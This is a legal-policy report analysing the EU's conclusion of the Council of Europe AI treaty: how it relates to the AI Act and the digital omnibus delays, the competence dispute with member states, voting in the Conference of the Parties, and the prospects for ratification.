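Two of the laws in the preamble help the EU apply the treaty's provisions on democracy. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate. The regulation on political advertising requires transparency about the use of AI to spread political advertisements, as the Commission notes in its memorandum, available on EU Monitor.

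Cepeda and Cunha, the co-rapporteurs, described the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment as a "particularly important bridge" to the treaty in their explanatory statement for the European Parliament. Most public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must complete one before they first use an Annex III system. The duty also applies to companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not to a private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, an assessment must describe:

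- how the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if circumstances change.

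The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the Act differs from what the treaty requires in two respects. Article 16 of the treaty calls on parties to consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake, but Article 27 does not require organisations to consult anyone. The treaty also covers risks to democracy and the rule of law. Article 27 mentions only fundamental rights, although Article 1 of the Act counts democracy and the rule of law among the rights it protects. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI could affect others. An assessment limited to those 23 rights might miss some harms.

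### Does EU law already exceed the treaty?

Cepeda and Cunha told Parliament that EU law already protects people better and in more detail than the treaty. They are clearly right about several of the AI Act's rules. The Act bans a list of practices and backs its rules with fines, while the treaty bans nothing. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which the treaty does not explicitly require. The treaty leaves open the problem that a person may not know AI played a part in a decision. Article 26(11) of the Act solves this by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, though this duty does not start until December 2027.

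The claim is less convincing on remedies. Under Article 86, a person may ask a deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, this covers only decisions based on Annex III systems other than those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person. The treaty's duty to provide information applies to any AI system that could significantly affect human rights, whether or not it is listed.

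A complaint under the AI Act may not resolve an individual's case. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* quotes Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take the complaint into account when supervising AI systems, but the article does not require it to decide whether a claimant should have received her benefit. Under the treaty's explanatory report, a remedy should directly put the problem right. That kind of remedy would usually come from an appeal body or court, and Article 85 leaves those routes open. A data protection authority can also help, and a complainant can take that authority to court if it fails to handle her complaint.

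The co-rapporteurs' claim is therefore mostly right if it refers to EU law as a whole. It would be wrong about the AI Act alone, which has stricter rules than the treaty for systems it classes as high-risk but few rules for others.

### Public services outside the high-risk list

A public authority's AI system can seriously affect people without being classed as high-risk. In the omnibus, EU lawmakers cited tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example of bias outside the high-risk category. They warned that such bias can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services.

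Suppose a city uses such a tool to decide who gets a taxi licence. If the tool is not high-risk, the AI Act does not require a risk management system, an impact assessment or an explanation to rejected drivers. Under strict conditions, the omnibus allows the city to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, but it expressly creates no duty to look. The treaty would cover the tool because the city is a public authority and a biased refusal could deprive someone of their livelihood.

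The Act's exception for systems that pose no significant risk can also exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk category, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an official's assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their assessment and register the system, but under the omnibus they no longer have to include a summary of their reasons in the registration. Authorities may still ask for the full assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, so many systems that score individuals remain high-risk.

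Defenders of the EU's approach can answer that the treaty doesn't require every safeguard to come from a law about AI. The GDPR applies to the taxi licence tool because it uses applicants' personal data. The city must have a lawful basis for using the data and must carry out a data protection impact assessment if the risks are high. The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In 2025 it held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A rejected driver could use both rulings if the city's officials largely followed the tool's score.

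This answer is weaker if an official gives real weight to other evidence, because the decision may then fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions even though the score helped determine it. The treaty's duty covers decisions that a system "substantially informed", which is probably a lower threshold. The driver would still have the general right to see his personal data and to appeal under national law, but might not learn how the system had scored him.

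EU equality law also has gaps. Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection and access to goods and services, including housing. Directive 2000/78/EC covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment, and it excludes payments from state benefit schemes. If a benefits system wrongly scored disabled people as fraud risks, neither directive would clearly help them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on more grounds, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. National equality law would often provide the missing protection. The "exclusively" clause does not account for this, because it mentions only EU law, but another party examining the EU's compliance would probably ask whether people were protected in practice.

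### Police and migration authorities

The AI Act classifies many police and migration systems as high-risk but contains exceptions for police and migration authorities. The treaty's national security exemption explains only some of these exceptions, because it does not cover ordinary policing or immigration decisions.

Article 5 generally prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists three exceptions: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or another serious threat to life or safety, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law that allows such use. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, though in urgent cases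 the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The police must also have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment.

Other bans are limited in scope. The Act prohibits systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but not systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts. Its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not apply to police interviews or border checks. Uses outside these bans can still be high-risk, but authorities may proceed if they meet the Act's requirements.

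Providers and public authorities will register police and migration systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public. The law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that the right to an explanation has exceptions under EU and national law. AI components in use before August 2027 in the EU's large border and migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act.

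General EU law fills some of these gaps. Directive (EU) 2016/680, the data protection law for the police, requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data and restricts solely automated decisions. Immigration authorities are normally subject to the GDPR. The AI Act also requires member states to have police and migration AI systems supervised by data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, which can examine records that the public cannot see. The treaty also allows some secrecy.

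These laws protect privacy better than they protect people's ability to challenge a decision. A traveller whom a system has flagged for extra questioning may never find out, and so may not know there is anything to challenge. Directive 2000/43/EC does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, or the conditions under which non-EU citizens may enter and live in the EU. The exceptions do not necessarily breach the treaty, but the EU would find it hard to show that its law goes further than the treaty in this area.

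The EU has chosen the narrowest reading of the treaty on national security. The treaty lets parties apply it to national security activities, but the Council's decision describes them as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, so no government will have to apply the treaty to such activities.

### How the digital omnibus changed the timetable

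In March 2026, less than two months after recommending consent to the treaty, IMCO and LIBE approved a report on the omnibus that called for postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Agence Europe, the report also proposed banning "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of people.

The Council of the EU gave final approval to the AI Digital Omnibus on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started.

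| AI Act rules | Earlier date | Date under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a high-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
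| Bans on AI-generated sexual images of real people without consent, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU's lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the Act's requirements were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce those requirements. Starting on time would have raised costs and risked uneven enforcement. The Commission had proposed making the starting date depend on whether standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council of the EU chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates make it easier for the EU to tell the treaty's other parties when the Act, its main law for implementing the treaty, will apply in full.

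The delay also allows more systems to be exempt from the high-risk rules. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The omnibus moved the cut-off for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so systems introduced in those 16 months can also qualify. A provider that has lawfully supplied one unit of a system before the cut-off may keep supplying the same model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same.

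Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private companies have no such deadline. An employer could in principle keep using a recruitment system from 2027 indefinitely without the Act's high-risk safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the EU's declaration that it will apply the treaty's main chapters to private actors through the AI Act, although the GDPR and equality law would still apply. In practice, providers often redesign AI systems, and many systems will lose the exemption as a result.

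The omnibus made a modest change to impact assessments. Under the earlier text, a fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" any data protection assessment that overlapped with it. An organisation may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, must allow for this in the questionnaire it is preparing. All six required elements of the fundamental rights assessment remain. The change should save some duplicated work, but a hurried organisation might copy its data protection assessment and give too little thought to harms such as eviction or discrimination.

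Several other changes affect the treaty's duties:

- Equality bodies and other rights authorities now ask market surveillance authorities for documents under the AI Act, and those authorities must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The rights authorities keep any powers they have under other laws to ask an organisation directly.
- Providers and deployers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI, where previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it as far as they could. The treaty only requires parties to "encourage and promote" digital skills, so the weaker rule is unlikely to breach it.
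- The bans on sexual images go beyond the treaty, which does not itself ban any use of AI.

### A housing benefit system before and after the delay

Suppose a city in an EU country starts using an AI system in October 2026 to rate people's eligibility for housing benefit, and officials see the rating before making the final decision. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Because this system profiles applicants, its provider cannot claim an exemption from that category.

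In December 2026 the city already has duties under several laws. It must not use the system for a banned practice, and it must support its staff's knowledge of AI. Under the GDPR, it needs a lawful basis for using applicants' data and probably a data protection impact assessment. It must not discriminate by ethnic origin. If the city also has a chatbot for questions about benefits, the chatbot's provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

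The claimant's right to an explanation under the AI Act is less certain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists the right as starting on 2 August 2026, a date the omnibus did not change. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classes benefit systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems could delay the right further. A claimant who wants an explanation now would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

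If the city had introduced the system in January 2028, it would have had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment first. The provider would have had to manage risks, check the data for bias, document the system and design it so that staff could oversee it. The city would have had to keep the system's logs, assign competent people to oversee it and tell claimants about its use. Because the city started using the system in October 2026, it and the provider can leave most of these duties until August 2030, unless the system's design changes significantly after 2 December 2027.

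The delay doesn't breach the treaty now, because the treaty was not in force when the omnibus took effect. International law requires parties that have ratified a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, but postponing some rules while keeping others in place would hardly do that.

The treaty's duties on remedies and risk management do not include a transition period that matches the AI Act's. Once the treaty is in force, the EU will therefore have to show that people have adequate protection until the Act's transition period ends. The EU could point out that the treaty accepts existing laws as a way to comply, and that the city already has to assess data protection risks and answer complaints. It could add that rules without standards or working authorities would have given people little protection in practice.

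This defence would probably succeed against a general complaint about the delay. It would be weaker if a claimant lost her benefit because of a faulty rating and the city had no records showing how the system produced it. The GDPR requires the city to account for its use of her data, but it does not require the technical documentation and automatic logs that the AI Act will. If the official had also considered other evidence, the claimant might be unable to rely on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions either. The treaty's duty to document such systems could then apply up to four years before the AI Act's.

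The city can avoid this problem by carrying out a full impact assessment, keeping logs and telling claimants about the system before the deadline. Nothing in the omnibus prevents this. A government that wanted to require all its public bodies to do the same would have to check how far the AI Act's full harmonisation allows it. The argument that governments are free to do so is strongest for impact assessments.

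## Why the EU joins the treaty without its member states

Under EU law, the EU has the power to join this treaty, and its member states do not. The Council of the European Union reached that conclusion in its decision of 21 April 2026 because the treaty overlaps with the AI Act. Governments accepted the result, but several worried about losing influence. The 27 countries will share one seat, and perhaps one vote, in the Conference of the Parties, the members' body that will monitor and interpret the treaty. The EU will therefore ask for 27 votes. If it doesn't get them, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join too.

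### How overlap with the AI Act excludes the member states

In some areas, such as customs tariffs, the EU has exclusive competence, meaning that only the EU may act or make treaties. In others, including most of the internal market, it shares power with the member states. An agreement that falls entirely under exclusive competence is "EU only". If part of an agreement falls under the member states' powers, they usually join alongside the EU in a "mixed" agreement, which each country must approve under its own constitution.

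Article 3(2) TFEU gives the EU exclusive power to conclude a treaty where doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope", even in an area where it shares the power to make laws with its member states. The Council reasons that the treaty and the AI Act largely cover the same actors, activities and duties, so the treaty may affect the Act's rules. The Council therefore concludes that "only the Union should become a party".

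If France and Poland joined separately, they could interpret the duty to document AI systems differently. A company selling one recruitment tool in both countries could then face two sets of requirements, although the AI Act is supposed to give it a single set.

The EU's Court of Justice does not require proof of such a conflict. The European Commission's June 2024 proposal for signing the treaty cites four of the Court's rulings. The first, *Commission v Council* (C-114/12), also concerned a Council of Europe treaty, a proposed convention on the rights of broadcasters. In 2011 EU ministers and national governments decided that the EU and the member states would negotiate it jointly. The Commission challenged that decision, arguing that EU copyright directives already covered most of the subject. The Council of the EU replied that the convention might also deal with matters outside those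 directives.

The Court annulled the decision in September 2014. It held that member states may not make treaty commitments outside the EU institutions in an area that EU rules already cover "to a large extent". This applies even if the EU rules and the planned treaty do not overlap completely, and even if the commitments would be fully compatible with EU law.

### Portugal's and Italy's objections

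Two governments disputed the claim of exclusive competence in statements for the record. Portugal argued in August 2024 that the treaty covers matters of shared competence, particularly those that the AI Act leaves out. It cited national security, which the treaty does not exempt completely, in a statement that the Council of the European Union published with the result of the vote on signature. Italy made a similar argument in July 2025, according to the Council of the European Union, and added that the AI Act needs national legislation to take full effect.

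Italy's second point is weak. Many EU laws require governments to appoint authorities or set penalties without giving them back the power to make treaties on the subject. Portugal's argument is better, because there are no common EU rules on national security for the treaty to affect. The treaty also deals with courts, elections and remedies, which national law largely governs, and with public-sector AI systems on which the AI Act imposes few duties.

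But the Court's test allows such gaps. The Commission can also argue that lawmakers chose to regulate lower-risk systems lightly, and that separate national commitments would upset that choice. The Court would probably have agreed with the Commission, though the case is less clear than the one on broadcasters. Any member state could have asked for a ruling before the EU concluded the treaty, but the ministers went ahead without one.

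### No national ratifications

The member states do not have to ratify the treaty, and under the Council's reasoning they may not do so unless the EU authorises them. The treaty will have consequences for every member state, as AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* says, but these follow from EU law and not from 27 national ratifications. Parliament gave consent in March 2026, which is not ratification, though the article describes the vote as one "to ratify the convention". The article also says the vote set off a process with requirements for all 27 member states and "50+ other signatories", but the treaty had 21 signatories in October 2026, including the EU.

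EU law, rather than the treaty, is the obstacle to member states joining. Article 30 of the treaty opens it for signature by every member of the Council of Europe, which includes all 27 EU countries. None of the ten countries that signed alongside the EU in September 2024 was an EU member. If a member state ratified without authorisation, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice. The member states' absence also means 27 fewer countries can help the treaty reach the number of ratifications it needs.

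### Article 114 without Article 16

The decision to conclude the treaty is based only on Article 114 TFEU, although the AI Act is also based on Article 16. The Commission justified this choice by pointing to the treaty's overlap with the Act. According to its memorandum on EU Monitor, a measure needs two legal bases only if it has several "inextricably linked" purposes, none incidental to another.

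The Commission did not show that the treaty is mainly about the internal market, and two laws can regulate the same activities for different reasons. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says the treaty focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not expressly regulate the market aspects of AI. The treaty also has an article on privacy and personal data.

EU lawmakers added Article 16 as a legal basis for the AI Act mainly because the Act limits police use of personal data, for example in facial recognition. Denmark and Ireland are exempt from some EU rules of this type. If the Council had cited Article 16 for the treaty, it might have had to settle whether the treaty applied in full to both countries.

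There is little sign of a dispute over Article 114. France, Portugal and Italy did not object to it in their statements. The Commission's 2024 proposal described the AI Act as resting "primarily" on Article 114. The Council of the European Union corrected this to "Articles 16 and 114" in its decision on signing, but left the treaty's own legal basis unchanged.

### One vote or 27

Article 23 of the treaty leaves the number of votes each party has in the Conference to the rules of procedure. The parties must adopt these rules by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. Any party could therefore block the EU's request for 27 votes, and the EU could block rules that gave it only one. The treaty does not specify what happens if the parties miss the deadline.

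The table shows the EU's share of the votes if every other party has one vote. The second row uses the 21 signatories that the Dutch treaty register Verdragenbank listed in October 2026. The third row assumes that all 30 non-EU countries that took part in the negotiations join.

| Parties | EU share with 1 vote | EU share with 27 votes |
|---|---|---|
| EU and 4 countries | 1 of 5 (20%) | 27 of 31 (87%) |
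| EU and the 20 other signatories | 1 of 21 (5%) | 27 of 47 (57%) |
| EU and all 30 non-EU negotiating countries | 1 of 31 (3%) | 27 of 57 (47%) |

A single vote would give the EU the same weight as Andorra or San Marino, although it would represent some 450 million people. With 27 votes, it could win any simple-majority vote alone until at least 27 other countries had joined. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need five other votes to pass a proposal among the current signatories, but it could still block one alone.

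The EU argues that 27 votes would give its countries the same weight as if each had joined separately. They make up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, and each would have had its own seat if EU law had allowed it.

Other parties have reason to resist giving the EU 27 votes, because a bloc that always votes together is more powerful than 27 governments that might disagree. Existing treaties also only partly support the EU's case. The UN climate convention lets the EU cast as many votes as it has member states that are parties to the convention. That formula would not produce 27 votes under the AI treaty, because no member state is a party to it. In the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, where the EU also acts in place of its member states, it has one vote.

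The EU's number of votes matters less for amending the treaty than for interpreting it. An amendment needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where each EU country has its own seat, and then the acceptance of every party. The EU could therefore block any amendment by refusing to accept it, however many votes it had. But the Conference also makes recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. If the rules allowed a majority to adopt these and the EU had only one vote, the Conference could recommend an interpretation of "substantially informed" or "other appropriate measures" that the EU had opposed.

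### If the EU does not get 27 votes

In its decision, the Council calls on the Commission to propose, in that case, that the member states "be empowered" to join alongside the EU. Article 2(1) TFEU allows this because it lets member states act in an area of exclusive EU competence if the EU authorises them. There is a precedent from 2019, when the Council authorised member states to ratify, in the EU's interest, the protocol updating the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which only states could join.

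The member states' option to join the convention themselves strengthens the EU's position in the talks on voting rights. Other countries could not keep them out, since Article 30 already allows every Council of Europe member to sign and ratify. A party that refused to give the EU 27 votes might therefore end up with 27 more parties, each with its own vote. The Conference of the Parties would still have to decide whether the EU itself had a further vote, and who would cast the member states' votes.

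The threat would be slow to carry out, though, because each country would have to complete its own ratification procedure, which could take years and might fail in some parliaments. Meanwhile, the EU could have one vote in a Conference that was already making recommendations.

It is also uncertain how firmly the Commission is committed. When governments approved the signing in August 2024, the Commission said that without 27 votes it would "consider other appropriate courses of action". It also insisted that nothing in the decision limited its right to choose what to propose. France, by contrast, called it extremely important that the Commission first seek 27 votes and, if that failed, propose that member states join. If neither happened, France said it would consider the EU's general interest poorly defended and examine "all appropriate steps". Italy gave a similar warning in 2025 but did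 not mention further steps.

By June 2025 the Commission had moved closer to the governments' position, writing in its memorandum that it "will propose" membership for them if the EU does not obtain the votes. The adopted decision uses the weaker "should propose", in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for a decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create obligations by themselves. If the Commission made no proposal, governments would have strong political grounds for complaint but an uncertain legal case.

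### What the governments secured

The same recitals contain four other safeguards for the member states.

The Commission will invite each member state to send one representative to Conference meetings as part of the EU delegation. These representatives can follow the discussions and advise, but the Commission will speak and vote for the EU.

Article 218(9) TFEU already requires the Council to decide the EU's position when a treaty body adopts acts with legal effects, such as the Conference's rules of procedure. The recital extends the Council's involvement to positions "whatever [their] nature", which would include the EU's position on a non-binding recommendation. France also asked that governments have enough time to negotiate these positions and that the Commission faithfully present what the Council agrees.

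The Commission should not discuss or take positions on AI activities related to national security. This protects an area that the member states regard as their own, but it also means that nobody can speak for them on the subject in the Conference. If the United Kingdom and Norway ratified and began discussing where the security exemption ends, the Commission would have to stay silent, and EU governments could not reply because they would have no seats of their own.

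The last safeguard is meant to stop this treaty from setting a precedent. The EU must assess afresh which powers belong to it and which to the member states for each future international agreement and for any amendment to this treaty. A later protocol on police use of AI could therefore be a mixed agreement even though the main treaty is not. But the recital cannot override Article 3(2) TFEU, so if EU rules already covered most of the protocol's subject, the Court could still find that only the EU may join it.

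Under these arrangements, a government will have to win its arguments in Brussels before the Conference meets. Suppose the Conference is considering a recommendation on AI in welfare offices, and Italy wants a less strict text than most other member states do. Once ministers had agreed a common position, the Commission would cast all 27 votes for it, including the one notionally representing Italy. Ministers may not always agree easily. In November 2025 Bulgaria and Hungary added their own statements to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), which set the EU's position on a separate Council of Europe recommendation on equality and AI.

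### When the safeguards entered the text

These safeguards were already in the Commission's June 2025 proposal for concluding the treaty, as the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* show. According to the Council of the European Union, officials from the member states examined the proposal on 10 June and 8 July 2025 and requested no changes. The adopted decision differs from the proposal only in small ways. For example, its last recital also approves the EU's two declarations, and the treaty's text appears separately in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission had planned to attach the text to the decision, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* shows.

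The governments made the main changes a year earlier, in the summer of 2024, when the Council was deciding whether to sign the convention. They rewrote some of the five short recitals in the Commission's proposal for signing and added others.

| Subject | Commission proposal, June 2024 | Council decision, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with EU law | The treaty's scope "coincides" with the AI Act and other EU law | The treaty's scope and provisions "coincide to a large extent" with the Act |
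| Votes in the Conference | Nothing | Aim for 27; otherwise the Commission should propose that member states join |
| EU delegation | Nothing | One representative from each member state |
| EU positions | Nothing | Council involvement in all of them |
| National security | Nothing | No Commission positions |
| Later agreements | Nothing | A fresh assessment of competence each time |

The first change made the legal argument more cautious and easier to defend, since the phrase "to a large extent" comes from the Court's own test. The Commission had already used that phrase to explain the test in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)264* (2024), but then claimed that the two laws' scopes simply coincide.

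The Commission objected to another addition, an article instructing it to arrange the signing. Citing a Court judgment of April 2024, it argued that the founding treaties already gave it that task, except in foreign and security policy, so the Council had no authority to set rules on it.

Open disagreement faded after that. Three member states, which the Council did not name, abstained on the signing in August 2024. The French and Portuguese statements do not show how those two governments voted. In July 2025 all delegations, including Italy's, voted to request Parliament's consent. Foreign ministers adopted the final decision in Luxembourg on 21 April 2026. It was item 32 in the Council of the European Union's *List of 'A' Items* (2026), which covers measures that ministers adopt without debate because their ambassadors have already agreed on them. The list includes no mention of statements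 by governments.

### Article 27: relations between EU members

The treaty's negotiators also planned for the possibility that EU countries would join individually. Under Article 27(2), known as a disconnection clause, parties that are EU members apply EU rules "in their mutual relations" on matters the treaty covers. They may not use the clause to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and they must still apply the treaty fully in their dealings with other parties.

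This part of the clause has no effect while the EU is a party without its member states. EU law governs relations between France and Germany on AI, as it would without the treaty. The clause would take effect if the member states joined under the fallback. France and Germany would then follow the AI Act between themselves, but each would have to comply fully with the treaty in its dealings with Japan, for instance, if Japan had ratified it.

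Even then, the clause would probably change little. Most duties in the AI treaty concern how a government protects people of any nationality from harmful uses of AI, so they involve few "mutual relations" between states. The clause would matter more in an extradition treaty, where one country makes requests of another.

A second sentence in Article 27(2), which could apply sooner, extends the rule to other parties "to the extent that they are bound by" the EU rules in question. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have signed the treaty and adopt much of the EU's internal market law through the European Economic Area agreement. If they ratify the treaty and the AI Act applies to them under that agreement, they could rely on the Act in their relations with one another and with the EU.

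## When the treaty takes effect and who supervises it

In late October 2026 the treaty was not yet in force, because only one of its 21 signatories, the EU, had ratified it. Four more must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Once the treaty takes effect, a conference of its parties will monitor how they apply it, but the treaty has no court of its own.

### The EU's ratification and the four still needed

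The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at the 135th session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe. It submitted its two declarations the same day. Under the declaration on territory, the treaty applies wherever the EU's founding treaties apply. That includes Réunion and the Canary Islands, but not the Faroe Islands, which belong to Denmark but are outside the EU.

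Article 30 of the treaty requires five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to agree to be bound before it can enter into force. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

If the last ratification needed arrived on 10 March 2027, the three-month waiting period would end on 10 June, and the treaty would take effect on 1 July for everyone who had ratified by 10 March. A country that ratifies later has its own waiting period. If it ratified on 20 August 2027, the treaty would bind it from 1 December.

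The EU counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs to take effect, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because it is not one. Its 27 countries don't count towards the three either, since the EU has exclusive competence over the treaty and they do not join separately. The three must therefore come from the other 19 Council of Europe members. Fifteen of these had signed by 23 October 2026, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not.

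| Signatories on 23 October 2026 | Number | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
| Other countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the four ratifications still needed can come from countries in the second row. Even if all five of them ratified, the treaty could not take effect until three countries in the first row had also ratified.

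According to the register's dates, nine countries signed with the EU on the opening day, one fewer than the Commission counted, and eleven more have signed since. Armenia signed on 27 January 2026, the day the European Parliament committees voted. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026).

Rotenberg counted 37 signatories for January 2025 because he treated the EU as 27 states. The register shows ten countries and the EU for that month, and the EU counts only once towards entry into force.

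### A false report that the treaty is in force

*Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) correctly described the rule for the treaty's entry into force. But according to an update added in August 2025, the treaty had enough ratifications and would take effect on 1 November 2025. The update lists the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified it.

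The register shows that the United Kingdom, Norway and Moldova have signed the convention but not ratified it. France has not signed separately, and under EU law it could not ratify without the EU's authorisation. In February 2026, more than three months after the supposed start date, the British MP Sir Desmond Swayne said at a parliamentary hearing that no signatory had yet ratified, and the minister giving evidence did not correct him.

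### Who might ratify next

**The United Kingdom** has promised to implement the treaty but has not set a date for ratifying it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that he saw "no significant obstacles". He added that the work involved was "pretty extensive", according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said it was an open question whether the government would extend the treaty's rules to all private companies.

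In the House of Lords on 23 June, Lord Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify the treaty. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, gave no date but replied that it is flexible, creates no new human rights obligations and allows regulation sector by sector, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* contains a similar promise to rely on "our existing human rights framework and sector-led regulation".

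The same parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, disagrees that existing law is good enough. In September its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government's reply was due on 14 November but had not appeared when campaigners wrote to the prime minister urging him to introduce a bill and ratify the treaty, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December.

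This disagreement affects when Britain could ratify. If ministers keep to their view that existing law is enough, they could ratify without a new act, though the treaty would then change little in Britain. If they accept the committee's criticism, ratification might have to wait for the bill. Either way, there should be some warning, because the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it.

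**Switzerland** has made a firmer commitment but will probably take longer. Its government, the Federal Council, decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the treaty and signed it the following month. Officials are drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web page from the Swiss communications office, OFCOM, dated 28 October. They plan to consult the public on the draft in spring 2027. The government must then revise the draft and take it through both chambers of parliament, and voters can demand a referendum on the result, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

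In the meantime the Swiss government is working on measures that need no legislation, such as industry standards and voluntary commitments. It has published a guide to help companies and trade associations write their own codes of conduct. The treaty accepts voluntary measures for some purposes, but the government evidently does not think they are enough by themselves.

Norway has already decided how it will treat private companies, which most other signatories still have to do. If the AI Act applies to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through the European Economic Area agreement, all three could use it to carry out much of the treaty, as the EU does. All three are also Council of Europe members, so together they could meet the requirement that three member states ratify. The register listed no ratification date for any of them.

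When Ukraine signed the treaty in May 2025, it declared that the treaty will not apply to territory under Russian occupation until the war has ended and Ukraine has regained control of its borders and restored constitutional order there. The declaration makes it easier for Ukraine to ratify during the war, since it would not be responsible for AI systems that Russian authorities use in occupied territory.

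Ukraine is also one of seven signatories that are candidates for EU membership. The others are Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Candidates have to bring their laws into line with the EU's, which would meet much of what the treaty requires. But the AI Act is demanding for a small administration, and candidates must adopt hundreds of other EU laws as well.

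The United States signed in 2024 "under the previous Administration", as a speaker in the House of Lords said in Parallel Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). Hoxtell's view that it is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump still seems right. Rotenberg expected the US to influence whether the other non-European negotiating states joined, as it had with the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty.

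**Canada and Japan** had not ratified by October 2026 either. Canada could use the treaty's only permitted reservation, which is for federal states. A state that uses it must still apply the treaty to its central government. Where its constitution does not oblige provinces or similar bodies to legislate, it need only inform them of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act. The United States and Switzerland could also use the reservation. It could leave a large gap in any country where provinces or states run the police, schools and welfare offices.

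### How long earlier treaties took

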